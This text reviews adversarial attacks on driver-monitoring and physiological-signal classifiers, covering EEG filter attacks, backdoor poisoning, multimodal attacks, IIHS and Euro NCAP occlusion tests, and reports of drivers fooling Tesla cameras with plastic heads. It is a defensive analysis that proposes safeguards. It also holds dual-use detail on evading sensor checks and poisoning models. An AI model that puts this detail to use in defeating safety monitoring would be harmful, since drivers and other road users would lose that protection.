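Many cabin cameras use near-infrared light, which people cannot see. They light the driver's face with their own lamps, so they work at night, and they record brightness but not colour. None of the attack figures given here comes from such images. In infrared, a red patch that stands out in a colour photograph may match the skin around it, and two inks that look different to a person may look the same. A face on a phone screen may appear nearly black, because most phone screens emit little infrared light. Some sunglasses let infrared through, so the camera can still record eyes that look hidden to a passenger.

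These properties defeat some simple tricks and make printed patterns harder to design, but the picture is still a grid of numbers, and anyone with the model and the digital frames can compute a perturbation for it. An attacker who wants a physical object can test different materials with an inexpensive infrared camera and keep the ones that show up.

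## Laboratory experiments on body signals and combined sensors

Models that use body signals have proved about as easy to mislead as voice and face models once an attacker can alter the data. Developers sometimes add these signals to a camera or microphone, partly in the hope that a heartbeat is harder to fake than a smile. Experiments on combined sensors show that a system with two inputs can fail even when the attacker can alter only one of them.

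### What the signals measure

Heart rate variability is the variation in time between heartbeats. When a heart beats 75 times a minute, the intervals average 800 milliseconds, but one may last 780 and the next 830. One branch of the nervous system prepares the body for effort and speeds the heart up, while another calms the body and slows the heart down, so the pattern of intervals carries some information about stress and alertness. An electrocardiogram (ECG) picks up the heart's electrical activity through electrodes, and a smartwatch detects the pulse with light.

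Skin conductance is how easily a weak electric current passes through the skin. It rises with sweating, which increases when a person is aroused. Fear and delight can both raise it, so it indicates an emotion's strength better than its type. Wu and colleagues describe relaxation training in which software estimates a user's state from skin conductance and displays the estimate, so that the user can learn to calm down.

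Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Certain slow rhythms tend to strengthen as a person becomes drowsy, and researchers have trained models to estimate emotion from EEG. The signal is only millionths of a volt, so a blink or a clenched jaw can obscure it.

Nearly all the attacks that Wu and colleagues reviewed in 2021 targeted EEG or ECG, and none targeted skin conductance. The reviewers had found no attack on a system that infers emotion from body signals, but they expected existing methods to work on one because its models are not fundamentally different from those already attacked. An attacker may not need those methods for skin conductance, because the signal is a single, slowly changing number that changes with a damp finger or a loose electrode.

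### From the skin to the server

A body signal passes through several places where someone could alter it.

| Place | What an attacker could do | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Skin | Breathe slowly, exercise, or loosen or dampen the contact | The wearer |
| Sensor | Play a recorded signal to the device, or add a pulse while it records | The wearer, or someone who handles the device |
| Radio link | Intercept the data, change it and send it on | Someone within radio range |
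| Phone | Alter the software that cleans the signal or computes its features | The wearer, or a malicious app |
| Server | Tamper with the training data or the stored score | An insider or intruder |

The added pulse comes from a backdoor attack that Wu and colleagues consider the most practical one on EEG up to 2021. The attacker inserts brief, regular pulses into some training recordings, and the same pulses later make the model output the label the attacker chose. The pulses work on any recording and sensor channel, regardless of when the recording starts, so the attack avoids all four constraints that limited the earliest attacks on brain signals.

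### Drowsiness from heartbeats

In *Adversarial Robustness and Feature Impact Analysis for Driver Drowsiness Detection*, Vitorino, Rodrigues and colleagues (2023) ran what they believed was the first robustness test of drowsiness models based on heart rate variability. They used a public dataset of 14 healthy people, with a mean age of 23, who took reaction-time tests while fully awake, moderately tired and sleep-deprived. The researchers labelled a later session drowsy if most of the person's reactions in it were abnormally slow compared with their first session.

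The researchers cut the ECG recordings into windows of 60 to 210 seconds and computed 31 features for each, such as the average heart rate and the spread of the intervals between heartbeats. They then trained four types of model: a support vector machine, which separates the classes with a boundary; a nearest-neighbour model, which uses the labels of similar examples; and two that combine many small decision trees. They scored each model by its F1, which combines the share of its drowsiness warnings that were correct with the share of drowsy windows it detected.

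The best model, a support vector machine with two-minute windows, reached an F1 of 81.58%. Models with only 18 of the features did just as well, and the researchers attacked six of these. They tried to change "drowsy" predictions to "awake", the error that a driver annoyed by warnings would want. The attack used only the model's output label and kept each feature, and combinations of features, within realistic ranges. Only one of the six models kept an F1 above 60%, and the support vector machines' F1 fell the most.

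Adversarial training helped a great deal. After the researchers added one altered copy of each drowsy window to the training data, a decision-tree model with 150-second windows kept an F1 of 79.19%, and every attack on it failed. The nearest-neighbour model scored 72.62% under attack. Its F1 on unaltered data was 83.33%, up from 77.07% before adversarial training. Some of that gain may have come simply from the extra copies, which doubled the number of drowsy examples in a dataset that had too few of them.

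The scores are probably too high, both before and after the attack. Neighbouring windows shared half their heartbeats, and Vitorino and colleagues assigned windows at random, 70% to training and 30% to testing. A test window with two neighbours therefore had about a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²) of having at least one of them in the training set, with the same label. The model could score well by recognising a person's session, which would not help it with a new driver. The same method generated the attacks and the altered training copies, so the test does not show how the models would perform under a different attack.

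The attack changed the computed features, which an attacker can do directly only with access to the phone or server. An attacker at the sensor has to produce heartbeats with the right timing. A small perturbation of the ECG waveform may not do this, because heart rate variability depends only on when each beat occurs. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which such perturbations changed the diagnosis for 74% of correctly classified recordings from a personal heart monitor, and two specialists could not see the changes. But that model looked for abnormal heart rhythms in the whole waveform, not just the timing of beats.

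The driver has a simpler method, which is to breathe slowly. The heart speeds up slightly as a person breathes in and slows as they breathe out, so the intervals between heartbeats vary with the breath. At 15 breaths a minute, this variation has a frequency of 0.25 hertz, which is in the study's high-frequency band of 0.15 to 0.40 hertz. At six breaths a minute, it is 0.1 hertz, in the low-frequency band. Slow breathing therefore changes the ratio of the two bands, which is one of the 18 features. The driver would still have to find out whether this moved the score towards "awake".

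The researchers set out to test faulty data as well as attacks, but they report no separate result for sensor faults. A single fault can have a large effect. Suppose a window contains 150 intervals of about 800 milliseconds, and the differences between successive intervals have a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds. If the sensor misses one beat, two intervals merge into one of 1,600 milliseconds, which adds a rise and a fall of 800 milliseconds to the differences. That standard deviation, which is also one of the 18 features, increases to about 98 milliseconds. Software can discard an interval that long, but an operator should check that it does before worrying about computed attacks.

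### Attacks on brain signals

The attack on EEG closest to an emotion-aware system in use targets estimates of driver drowsiness. *EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* (2020), a survey, describes a white-box attack that shifts the estimate by at least a fixed amount. This is more useful to an attacker than a random error because a large enough shift takes the score below the warning threshold. Wu and colleagues add that the altered recordings looked the same as the originals and also worked against models the attacker did not know.

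Later work made attacks on EEG easier to carry out. Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, replaced the added perturbation with a filter:

x' = Wx

Here x holds the signals from all the electrodes, and W is a table of weights that mixes a little of each signal into the others. For example, if one electrode reads 10 microvolts and another 4, a weight of 0.1 between them changes the first reading to 10.4. The attacker computes W by minimising

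−L(Wx, y) + α·MSE(Wx, x)

The first term rewards wrong labels (L is the model's loss for the true label y), and the second penalises visible distortion. The researchers searched for the largest α that still reduced the model's accuracy to chance. The attacker computes the filter once and it works on every recording, so the attacker doesn't need to know when a recording starts.

The table gives the balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of EEGNet, a small network designed for EEG, when the researchers trained and tested it on the same people.

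| What the recordings measured | People | No attack | Random filter | Computed filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to good or bad feedback | 16 | 74.0% | 73.0% | 50.1% | 50% |
| Imagined movement of hands, feet or tongue | 9 | 66.5% | 66.1% | 25.2% | 25% |
| Response to a target image | 8 | 80.7% | 80.6% | 48.3% | 50% |

A filter computed on one network also lowered the accuracy of others to near chance, so an attacker without access to the target network could compute the filter on a substitute. However, the attacker has to insert the filter into the software that processes the signal, and cannot use it to choose which label the network outputs.

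In a second experiment, Meng and colleagues planted a backdoor by poisoning 5% of the training recordings, which they passed through a random filter and gave the label they wanted. When they tested the trained models on people who were not in the training data, applying the same filter produced that label in about 90% to 99.9% of recordings that should have had another. When training and test recordings came from the same person, which left much less training data, the range was 41% to 97%. Accuracy on ordinary recordings fell by less than five percentage points. On average over the three datasets, poisoning 4% of the training data was enough for 90% success with EEGNet, and poisoning 1% gave 50%. The backdoors in speech models described earlier had been tested only with 10% or more of the data poisoned, so the low poisoning rates here are a greater worry for anyone who trains on public recordings.

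None of the three datasets measured emotion. *Time-Frequency Jointed Imperceptible Adversarial Attack to Brainprint Recognition with Deep Learning Models* (2024) used SEED, an emotion dataset of 15 people, but the models it attacked identify people rather than emotions. These experiments make it likely that an attack on an EEG emotion model would work, but they don't measure how well.

Chen and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, trained detectors on recordings of feedback responses and imagined movement. One detector used local intrinsic dimensionality, the measure described earlier for speech. The detectors could identify both white-box and black-box attacks, but white-box attacks were easier to catch. This is a weakness because most outsiders can only use black-box attacks. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the white-box test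 included only attacks that had fooled the model, while the black-box test also included failed attacks, which do no harm if they go undetected.

### A claim of near-perfect robustness

In *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure*, Chowdhury and Hossain (2026) report that a small network they designed reached an average accuracy of 99.97% under attack. They turned EEG recordings into spectrogram images and compared their network with three established ones. One dataset covered imagined movement in nine people. The other came from 15 patients with depression who were receiving magnetic brain stimulation, and its labels recorded whether their scores on a depression questionnaire had fallen by at least half after treatment. The second dataset is closer to health care, but its labels describe a change over several weeks, not the patient's mood during the recording.

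The 99.97% score cannot be taken at face value because the same network scored 88.21% on unaltered data and 73.02% in an initial attack. The later attacks therefore appear to have improved its performance. Chowdhury and Hossain acknowledge that the results look unusually strong and attribute them to the spectrograms, consistent training and the averaging of ten models.

A likelier explanation is that the network learned to recognise the attack. The fast gradient sign method uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the pattern differs between labels. A network trained on such images can use the pattern to predict the label, which makes attacked images easier to classify than clean ones. An attack with many small steps would be a better test. Chowdhury and Hossain describe one in their methods but give results only for the single-step attack.

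The comparison has other problems. One of the established networks scored 24.91% without an attack, which is no better than guessing among four classes. Another, EEGNet, scored 42.35%, although Meng's group obtained 66.5% with it on the same imagined-movement recordings, which they prepared differently. The study also doesn't report results separately for each dataset. The network's four outputs match the four imagined movements rather than the two treatment outcomes, so the study offers no clear evidence on depression.

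### Changing what the person sees

An attacker can also manipulate the person instead of the recording. In *Adversarial Stimuli* (2022), Upadhayay and Behzadan asked seven people to play the video game Pong through an EEG headset. The players imagined throwing a ball to move the paddle up and kicking one to move it down. In the attacked version, the ball and paddle flickered 20 times a second at random intervals.

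All seven players did worse with the flicker. In the full game, the average score fell from 17.14 to 8. In a simpler warm-up with a stationary ball, it fell from 6.3 to 3.7 out of 12, according to the individual scores (the average printed in the paper, 3.17, does not match them).

The flicker may have disturbed the brain signal, since the rhythms associated with imagined movement grew weaker. It may also have made the ball harder to follow, which would lower scores even with an ordinary joystick. Upadhayay and Behzadan looked for signs of divided attention in the EEG and found little support for that second explanation, but they did not run the joystick test that would distinguish the two. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the experiment had only seven players and they do not mention varying the order of the two versions.

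The players were controlling a game, and the software did not infer their emotions. A similar attack on an emotion-aware system would be easier in one respect, because startling or upsetting someone requires no knowledge of the model. If a loud noise raises a driver's heart rate and skin conductance, encryption and filters for computed perturbations would not help, because the sensors are recording a real change.

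### What happens when one of two inputs is attacked

Wu and colleagues suggest combining several signals, since an attacker generally has to perturb each one separately, although this makes the system more complex and costly. They cite no test of the idea. Two later studies tested combined inputs, and the results depend heavily on how the model combines those inputs.

*Adversarial Robustness in RGB-Skeleton Action Recognition* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines colour video with skeleton data, the positions of a person's joints over time. One of its datasets, iMiGUE, contains 18,419 clips of sports players and was made for research on emotion. Its labels name 32 small gestures that may be signs of emotion, rather than emotions themselves. The table shows accuracy under an attack that takes ten small gradient steps.

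| Input | Accuracy on iMiGUE |
|---|---|
| Video alone, clean | 59.48% |
| Skeleton alone, clean | 46.86% |
| Both, clean | 62.37% |
| Both, only the skeleton attacked | 19.94% |
| Both, only the video attacked | 0.35% |
| Both, both attacked | 0.24% |

Without an attack, adding the skeleton to the video raised accuracy by about three points. When the researchers attacked only the video, the combined model was almost always wrong, even though the clean skeleton alone would have given 46.86% accuracy. The network had learned to combine features as if neither input had been tampered with, so a large enough error in the video features outweighed the skeleton's contribution.

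Adversarial training on attacked video raised accuracy under that attack to 47.32%, but accuracy fell to zero when the skeleton was attacked instead. Accuracy on clean data was also 47.32%, almost the same as with the skeleton alone, so the model seems to have learned to ignore the video. After training on attacked skeletons, accuracy was about 60% when the skeleton was attacked and zero when the video was attacked.

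The researchers' defence gives each input adjustable weights and trains on attacks against both. On iMiGUE, its accuracy was 43.89% with the video attacked, 32.85% with the skeleton attacked and 32.94% with both attacked, far better than the undefended model. But its accuracy on clean data was also 43.89%, three points below an ordinary skeleton model, so here too the video seems to have added nothing. The defence worked much better on a larger dataset of everyday actions, with 81.65% accuracy on clean data and 66.52% with both inputs attacked.

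Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, studied why some inputs are weaker than others. They used CMU-MOSEI, in which a model judges a speaker's sentiment from video, audio and text, and UR-FUNNY, in which it detects humour from the same three inputs. A third dataset pairs images of digits with audio. They estimated how far an attack raises the model's loss as

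ΔL ≈ λ · Σ w_m · ‖∇_m L‖ · ‖x_m‖

Here x_m is the set of features from input m, ∇_m L measures how strongly the loss responds to them, λ is the strength of the attack, and w_m is the share of the attack directed at that input. Suppose the size of x_m times the size of ∇_m L is 6 for video, 2 for audio and 1 for text. An attack divided equally among the three inputs raises the loss by 3λ, and one directed entirely at video raises it by 6λ. Video was also the weakest input on CMU-MOSEI.

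Their defence, VARMAT, adds a penalty to adversarial training when the loss responds strongly to any input, so it corrects the weakest input most. The table shows the share of examples that the model classified correctly both before and after a strong attack aimed mainly at the weaker inputs. Both defended columns use the same basic training method.

| Dataset | No defence, clean | No defence, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked | With VARMAT, attacked |
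|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSEI (sentiment) | 77.9% | 0.0% | 55.1% | 64.9% |
| UR-FUNNY (humour) | 64.6% | 3.8% | 38.2% | 54.0% |
| AVMNIST (digits) | 69.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

VARMAT helped on sentiment and humour, but hardly at all on digits with this training method. With another method it reached 8.5% on digits. The humour result is less impressive than it looks, because always giving the same answer would score 50% if half the clips are funny.

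These attacks changed the features the model computes from each input, which is less realistic than changing a recording. When the researchers attacked the inputs instead, with a weaker attack relative to the inputs' size, robust accuracy on CMU-MOSEI with VARMAT ranged from 9.6% to 53.7%, depending on the training method. The method that gave 9.6% had scored 68.5% against a comparable attack on the features. The researchers caution that the input attacks may have produced impossible inputs, but protection at one point in the system does not guarantee protection at an earlier one.

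### Averaging and disagreement

How a system combines its scores can matter more than the number of sensors. Suppose a car computes one drowsiness score from the driver's heartbeat and another from a cabin camera, and warns the driver when the average is 0.6 or above. If a drowsy driver scores 0.7 on the heart sensor and 0.8 on the camera, the average is 0.75 and the car sounds a warning.

If an attacker lowers the camera score to 0.1, the average falls to 0.4 and the car gives no warning, even though the heart sensor alone would have triggered one.

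Suppose the car also treats a gap of more than 0.4 between the scores as a fault and alerts the driver. The attack creates a gap of 0.6, so it sets off the alert. But an attacker who knows the rule can lower the camera score to 0.4 instead. The average is then 0.55 and the gap only 0.3, so the car does nothing.

In general, let h be the clean score, t the warning threshold and g the largest gap allowed. The attacked score a has to satisfy two conditions:

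a < 2t − h, to keep the average below the threshold

a ≥ h − g, to keep the gap within the limit

The attacker can meet both conditions only if g > 2(h − t). In the example, 2 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.2, so limiting the gap to 0.2 stops the attack. For a driver whose heart score is only 0.62, the limit would have to be 0.04.

A tight limit also flags ordinary disagreement between scores that no one has tampered with. If the difference between two such scores has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.15, it exceeds 0.4 about 0.8% of the time and 0.2 about 18% of the time. With a new, independent pair of scores every two minutes, a limit of 0.4 would cause a false alert about once every four hours, while a limit of 0.2 would cause five or six an hour, too many for drivers to tolerate.

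Alternatively, the car could warn when either score reaches 0.6. An attacker would then have to lower both scores to suppress a warning. But false warnings would also be more common, and an outsider could cause them by raising only one score.

### When a second sensor helps

A second sensor helps only if attacking both sensors together is hard. If two sensors in one wristband send their data over the same radio link, whoever intercepts the link can change both signals. A skeleton that software extracts from a video also depends on that video. A heart sensor in the steering wheel and a camera with separate wiring are harder to attack together, unless the attacker controls the computer that receives both signals. No arrangement of sensors can identify a real fright as an attack, since it affects the heart and skin together.

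The two signals also need a known relationship for a disagreement between them to suggest tampering. An ECG and a blood pressure trace both follow the same heartbeats, and in one study that Wu and colleagues describe, comparing them detected even subtle alterations of the ECG with more than 90% accuracy. Facial expressions and heart rate have no such fixed relationship. A person with a calm face and a racing heart may be an attacker, but may also be hiding distress or have just climbed the stairs.

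Finally, the system has to respond safely when its sensors disagree. Wu and colleagues note that the simplest response to a suspicious input is to discard it, but that can give an attacker what they want. A patient who wants to avoid an alert from a wearable could loosen the band until the signals conflict and the software drops the reading. A safer system would request a new measurement and, if the conflict continued, refer the case to a person without assuming that the patient had cheated. A car has no clinician to consult, so its software should keep its warnings active and tell the driver that one sensor has become unreliable.

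## Driving: evidence from test tracks and roads, and workable safeguards

Cars on sale differ widely in how they respond when they can no longer detect the driver. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, tested this in 2024 on 14 partial driving automation systems. These systems steer within a lane and keep a distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to supervise them and be ready to take over, so the car has to monitor whether the driver is watching the road.

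### Covered lenses and covered faces

IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024) describes two ways of blocking the camera's view. The tester either covers the lens completely with black foil or drapes thin cheesecloth over a baseball cap, which hides the face from the camera but leaves the tester a clear view of the road. Each covering is tried before the automation is switched on and again while it is running. If the view is blocked beforehand, the automation must refuse to start or give an alert within five seconds of starting. If the view is blocked while the automation is running, it must give an alert within ten seconds. IIHS runs each test three times and counts the worst result.

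IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated one system acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The two Ford systems alerted the driver immediately when the tester covered the camera lens or the driver's face. The BMW system reacted to neither, and the Mercedes-Benz system had no driver-monitoring camera.

The overall ratings are an unreliable guide to how easily a driver could deceive each system, because IIHS adds up demerits from seven categories and only one of them is driver monitoring. On monitoring alone, none of the 14 systems was rated good, two were acceptable, four were marginal and eight were poor. The two acceptable systems, both Ford's, were still rated poor overall because each received 50 demerits in the category that covers seat belts and emergency braking, and a total above 49 is rated poor. General Motors' Super Cruise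 was rated poor for monitoring but marginal overall.

In one test, the tester tries to deceive the car by fixing a weight to the steering wheel, which can make the car register a hand that isn't there, and then holds a foam block the size of a phone in both hands. If the weight switches the automation off, the tester adjusts it until the automation stays on, so the test is a simple adaptive attack. The car passes if it gives an alert within 15 seconds. The Mercedes-Benz earned a marginal monitoring rating without a camera, and under IIHS's scoring rules it could do that only by passing this test and an easier one without the weight. The protocol has no equivalent test for cameras, such as showing them a photograph, a mask or a doll.

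These results are dated. IIHS's ratings page still listed the same 14 systems in January 2026, none from a model year after 2024. The two Tesla systems ran software that predated a December 2023 recall. *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, gives the recall's subject as "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse". By January 2026, Tesla had applied the remedy to 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, but that figure does not measure whether misuse fell.

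### Plastic heads in front of the camera

In June 2026, news outlets reported that some Tesla drivers in China were avoiding attention warnings by showing the cabin camera a small plastic head, which is a presentation attack. The heads cost 20 to 50 US dollars according to Electrek's *Tesla’s self-driving safeguards fooled by $30 doll heads*, and 10 to 40 according to NDTV's *At $10, "The Rock" Will "Assist" You Drive Tesla, Fool Safety Cameras*. Electrek adds that some sellers offer screens that display blinking eyes.

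Most of the evidence that doll heads can fool Tesla's Full Self-Driving comes from one Model 3 owner. He told Wired that he had used a head for 250 miles of a 400-mile trip, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Owners Are Using Doll Heads To Fool Full Self-Driving*. He said he could go 30 minutes without interruption while eating sunflower seeds with one hand and filming with the other. Neither Electrek nor InsideEVs reports an independent test or a reply from Tesla.

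If his account is accurate, the deception still only partly worked. At 70 miles an hour, 250 miles takes about 3.6 hours, so if his longest stretch without an alert was 30 minutes, something must have interrupted him at least seven times.

It is also unclear which system he was using. NDTV says it was Autopilot on the highway, but InsideEVs' headline refers to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system. The difference matters because, according to Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) recalls over 2 million cars in China* (2026), the standard assisted driving in Tesla's Chinese-built cars relied on sensing a hand on the steering wheel. If he was using that system, the car may not have been using the camera to check his gaze, and the plastic head may have made no difference. But NDTV also reports that the car would normally have warned him quickly for looking away. Someone could settle whether the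 head mattered by driving the same car on a closed track, with and without it, and counting the alerts.

The trade in plastic heads shows that people are paying to defeat the warnings, but it is weaker evidence that the heads work. The attacker here is the driver, a case that the 115-threat analysis of driver monitoring left out. Buyers need no technical skill because the seller has already designed the device.

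In August 2026, China's market regulator announced that Tesla was recalling 2,740,642 Model 3 and Model Y cars over driver monitoring. The regulator found that when assisted steering was on, the monitoring did not do enough to alert drivers who looked away from the road. Tesla's remedy is a remote software update that adds camera monitoring to the steering-wheel check. *Tesla to recall 3 million EVs in China over door-handle risk*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes the same defect.

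Electrek links the recall to the plastic heads, but the defect the regulator described is a lack of gaze alerts, not a camera that mistakes a doll for a driver. The update could increase demand for the heads, because the camera will now check the driver's gaze in cars that previously checked only for a hand. Tesla's response to the recalls includes "three-tier alerts", according to the headline of Internet Info Agency's *Tesla Responds to Recall of Nearly 3 Million Vehicles* (2026), but extra tiers help only after the camera has detected that the driver isn't watching.

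All of these cases concern attention. The camera estimates where the face and eyes are pointing, and a plastic head always faces the road. The reports don't cover emotion, but a system that inferred it from the same image would probably be vulnerable too, since it might classify a doll with a moulded smile as a cheerful driver.

### What Euro NCAP tests

Euro NCAP, the European organisation that awards star ratings to new cars, has a more detailed scheme than IIHS. The July version of its *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) gives driver monitoring 25 of the 30 points for driver engagement.

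| Driver state | Points | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | 5 | One look away from the road lasting 3 to 4 seconds |
| Short distraction | 5 | Repeated glances away, normally adding up to 10 seconds within 30 |
| Phone use | 5 | Repeated glances at a phone |
| Impairment | 4 | Drowsiness (2 points), or the effects of alcohol or drugs (2 points) |
| Microsleep | 2 | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds |
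| Sleep | 2 | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more |
| Unresponsive driver | 2 | Eyes closed for 6 seconds or more, or no look back at the road within 3 seconds of a warning |

No points depend on emotion. For most driver states, the car earns part of the score for warning the driver and the rest for adjusting its safety systems. For example, it must trigger its collision warning or automatic braking at least 0.2 seconds earlier for a distracted driver than for an attentive one. At 80 km/h, a car travels about 4.4 metres in that time. A driver who deceives the camera therefore loses some crash protection as well as the warning.

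The protocol requires the system to keep working in light from 1 lux (night) to 100,000 lux (bright day), and when the driver wears clear glasses or a face mask, or has a beard. The system may stop working when the driver wears dark sunglasses, a hat or thick eyelash makeup, or has a long fringe or a hand at the top of the steering wheel, but the car must then tell the driver within ten seconds. It may sound this notice only once per journey. A visual notice must stay on or reappear every ten minutes.

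Euro NCAP measures how dark sunglasses are at the wavelength the camera uses. A pair that looks dark but lets infrared through therefore counts as clear for an infrared camera, and the system has to work when the driver wears it.

Euro NCAP's ten-second notice to the driver applies only when a system is inactive or "non-functional", meaning that it has lost all its functions. A system that has lost one function, such as eye tracking, is "degraded". Read literally, the protocol therefore does not require a notice when dark glasses hide a driver's eyes but the camera can still follow the head. In that state, the car cannot detect a driver who looks down at a phone without moving the head.

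Manufacturers supply much of the evidence in a technical dossier, which they send to Euro NCAP at least two months before testing. A laboratory then checks a sample of the claims. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) requires the test driver to wear one randomly chosen accessory (a cap, a brimless hat, dark sunglasses or a face mask) and look at about half of the places where the manufacturer claims the car can detect a distracted gaze. If the camera is in the instrument cluster, the driver also grips the top of the wheel for at least ten seconds to check whether the car notifies the driver. The random choices make it harder for a manufacturer to tune a car to the test.

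Neither Euro NCAP document includes a test of deliberate deception. When a cap or a hand on the wheel hides part of the driver's face, the car should report that its view is poor. A plastic head doesn't block the camera's view, so a car could pass every occlusion test and still accept the head as a real driver.

Euro NCAP does, however, check for false alarms. On public roads, the test driver notes every distraction alert that sounds while they are looking at the road, and Euro NCAP may withhold points if a feature seriously annoys drivers. Manufacturers therefore risk losing points by making a system stricter, but not by failing to address the use of plastic heads to fool it. According to InsideEVs, drivers stop using a system that warns too often and easily defeat one that is too lax.

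One of Euro NCAP's rules may reduce drivers' motive to cheat. If a car also responds to distraction by adjusting its safety systems, for example by braking earlier, the manufacturer is allowed to let the driver silence further distraction warnings for the rest of the journey by acknowledging the first one. A driver who only dislikes the chime can then stop it without deceiving the camera, and the car will still brake earlier. The rule doesn't reduce the motive for a driver who wants to watch a film while the car steers itself.

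### European and United Nations rules

Star ratings are voluntary, but the EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires new cars to monitor for drowsiness and distraction and warn the driver. The drowsiness warning became compulsory for all new cars in July 2024. The distraction warning became compulsory for new types of car on the same date, and the regulation extends it to all new cars from July 2026. Above 50 km/h, the distraction warning must sound when the driver has looked down, away from the road, for about 3.5 seconds.

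Warnings for drowsiness and for looking away from the road need not use the same sensors. A manufacturer can estimate drowsiness without a camera, from steering and lane position, which a plastic head does not affect. Detecting that a driver has looked away usually requires a camera.

The regulation also requires both systems to process data inside the car, delete it immediately afterwards and keep it from third parties. This protects drivers from surveillance, but it also means that a manufacturer cannot collect pictures of plastic heads from its customers' cars to train a detector. It would have to buy the objects and photograph them itself.

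UN Regulation 155, the cybersecurity regulation that the EU applies to all new cars, requires manufacturers to run a management system that identifies threats to their vehicles, reduces the risks, and detects and responds to attacks on cars already sold. Its annex lists threats that manufacturers must consider. Most concern networks and software, but one entry covers tampering with the information a sensor collects, and gives the example of a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. A plastic head in front of a camera seems to fit that entry. The regulation requires an assessment and proportionate measures, but it does not specify a test in which somebody tries to deceive the camera.

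### Safeguards and what they stop

Electrek argues that Tesla should check that the face belongs to a live person, compare it with the driver's posture and give more weight to hidden eyes. The table adds other options. Its cost ratings are rough judgements that depend mainly on whether the safeguard needs new parts.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What gets past it | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
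| Liveness check | Photographs and motionless heads | Moving images, unless the car also measures depth | Few if the car waits a minute or two; more with dark glasses | Low for software, higher with a depth sensor |
| Agreement between gaze, steering and seat | Deception of a single sensor, if the others measure attention too | A driver who deceives several sensors | Moderate, because honest sensors often disagree | Low where the sensors already exist |
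| Authenticated camera link | Forged or altered pictures on the car's network | Anything in front of the lens | Very few | Moderate, and lowest at the design stage |
| Randomised camera settings | Replayed or inserted video | Solid objects | Few in the dark, more in strong sunlight | Low if software can control the camera and lamps |
| Safe response when monitoring is lost | Covering the lens or face to escape supervision | A false face that the camera accepts | As many as the times the camera loses the driver | Low |

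A liveness check looks for signs that a face belongs to a living person, such as blinks, small movements of the head or the faint change in skin brightness with each heartbeat. Blinking is the easiest to detect. If blinks came at random at an average of r per minute, the chance of seeing none in T minutes would be

P = e^(−rT)

A driver who blinks 15 times a minute would go half a minute without blinking about 0.06% of the time. A car that checked every half minute would raise a false alarm for that driver about once in 15 hours. For a driver who blinks only five times a minute, the chance is 8%, and the car would raise about ten false alarms an hour. If the car checked every two minutes instead, the second driver would get a false alarm about once in 700 hours. Real blinks are less random than this calculation assumes, but it shows that a longer wait can prevent most false alarms with little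 added delay. The Model 3 owner claimed up to 30 minutes without an alert, so a two-minute check would have caught a motionless head early in that period.

Blinking eyes on a screen would defeat this check. A depth sensor could detect that the screen is flat, or that a plastic head is much smaller and nearer than a real one, but every car would need the extra part. No liveness check helps against backdoors like those SecureGaze was designed to remove, because the face is real and the fault is in the model.

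Comparing sensors is of limited use while the car is steering itself. A seat sensor detects that somebody is sitting there, which is still true when a driver uses a plastic head to fool the camera. The driver barely turns the steering wheel in this mode, so a lack of steering is little evidence of inattention. The camera, seat sensor and steering sensor can therefore all agree while the driver watches a film. A touch sensor in the wheel adds more, because the driver would have to fool it separately. The car should also treat disagreement between sensors as a reason for caution, since the experiments on combined inputs showed that one attacked input can override an accurate one.

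Gaze movement over time may be the most useful comparison. Drivers look at their mirrors and instruments, and Euro NCAP lists those glances as part of driving. A face that stares straight ahead for ten minutes, through several lane changes, is either a doll or a person who has stopped paying attention. Both cases deserve a warning, so mistaking an inattentive driver for a doll would often still produce a useful warning. This check needs only software, although a manufacturer would have to test it on long, empty roads, where real drivers have fewer reasons to look around.

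An authenticated camera link protects against a different attacker, one who has broken into the car's network. The camera and the computer share a secret key. For each frame, the camera calculates a short code from the key, the frame number and the picture, and the computer repeats the calculation. If someone changes the picture, the codes no longer match. Including the frame number stops an attacker from resending an old picture with its old code. This would stop forged video like that which Peri and Wool inserted on an experimental car, unless the attacker had also stolen the key.

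Randomised camera settings can also expose false video. For example, the car could switch its infrared lamps between bright and dim in an unpredictable order, one level per frame. The brightness of a real face would follow that order. A recording made earlier would have a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of matching it over 20 frames. The check would also detect a screen in front of the camera if the screen produced its own light and barely reflected the lamps. A plastic head would pass because it reflects the lamps much as a face does.

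Varying the exposure may also weaken a perturbation computed for one setting. This benefit is smaller than the protection against replayed video, because an attacker can compute a perturbation that works on average across many settings, as with room echoes. Strong sunlight can overpower the lamps, in which case the car should wait and repeat the check before flagging anyone for tampering.

Of these measures, a liveness check with a long waiting time and a check on gaze movement seem the best first steps against the deception drivers reportedly use, because they need little or no new hardware. Authenticating the link is worth the expense mainly in cars where the camera shares a network with other equipment or where a false inference could stop the vehicle.

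### When monitoring is lost

Euro NCAP's occlusion rules require a car that detects a covered lens or face to tell the driver that monitoring has stopped. IIHS wants the automation not to start, or to begin escalating alerts, which removes the incentive to cover the camera.

Switching the automation off abruptly would also be dangerous. IIHS criticised the BMW system and one Nissan system for turning off without an alert when the driver disabled a safety feature, because the driver might not have realised that the car had stopped steering. The IIHS protocol requires the car to keep steering and controlling its speed until the driver has taken over, and only then to lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the drive.

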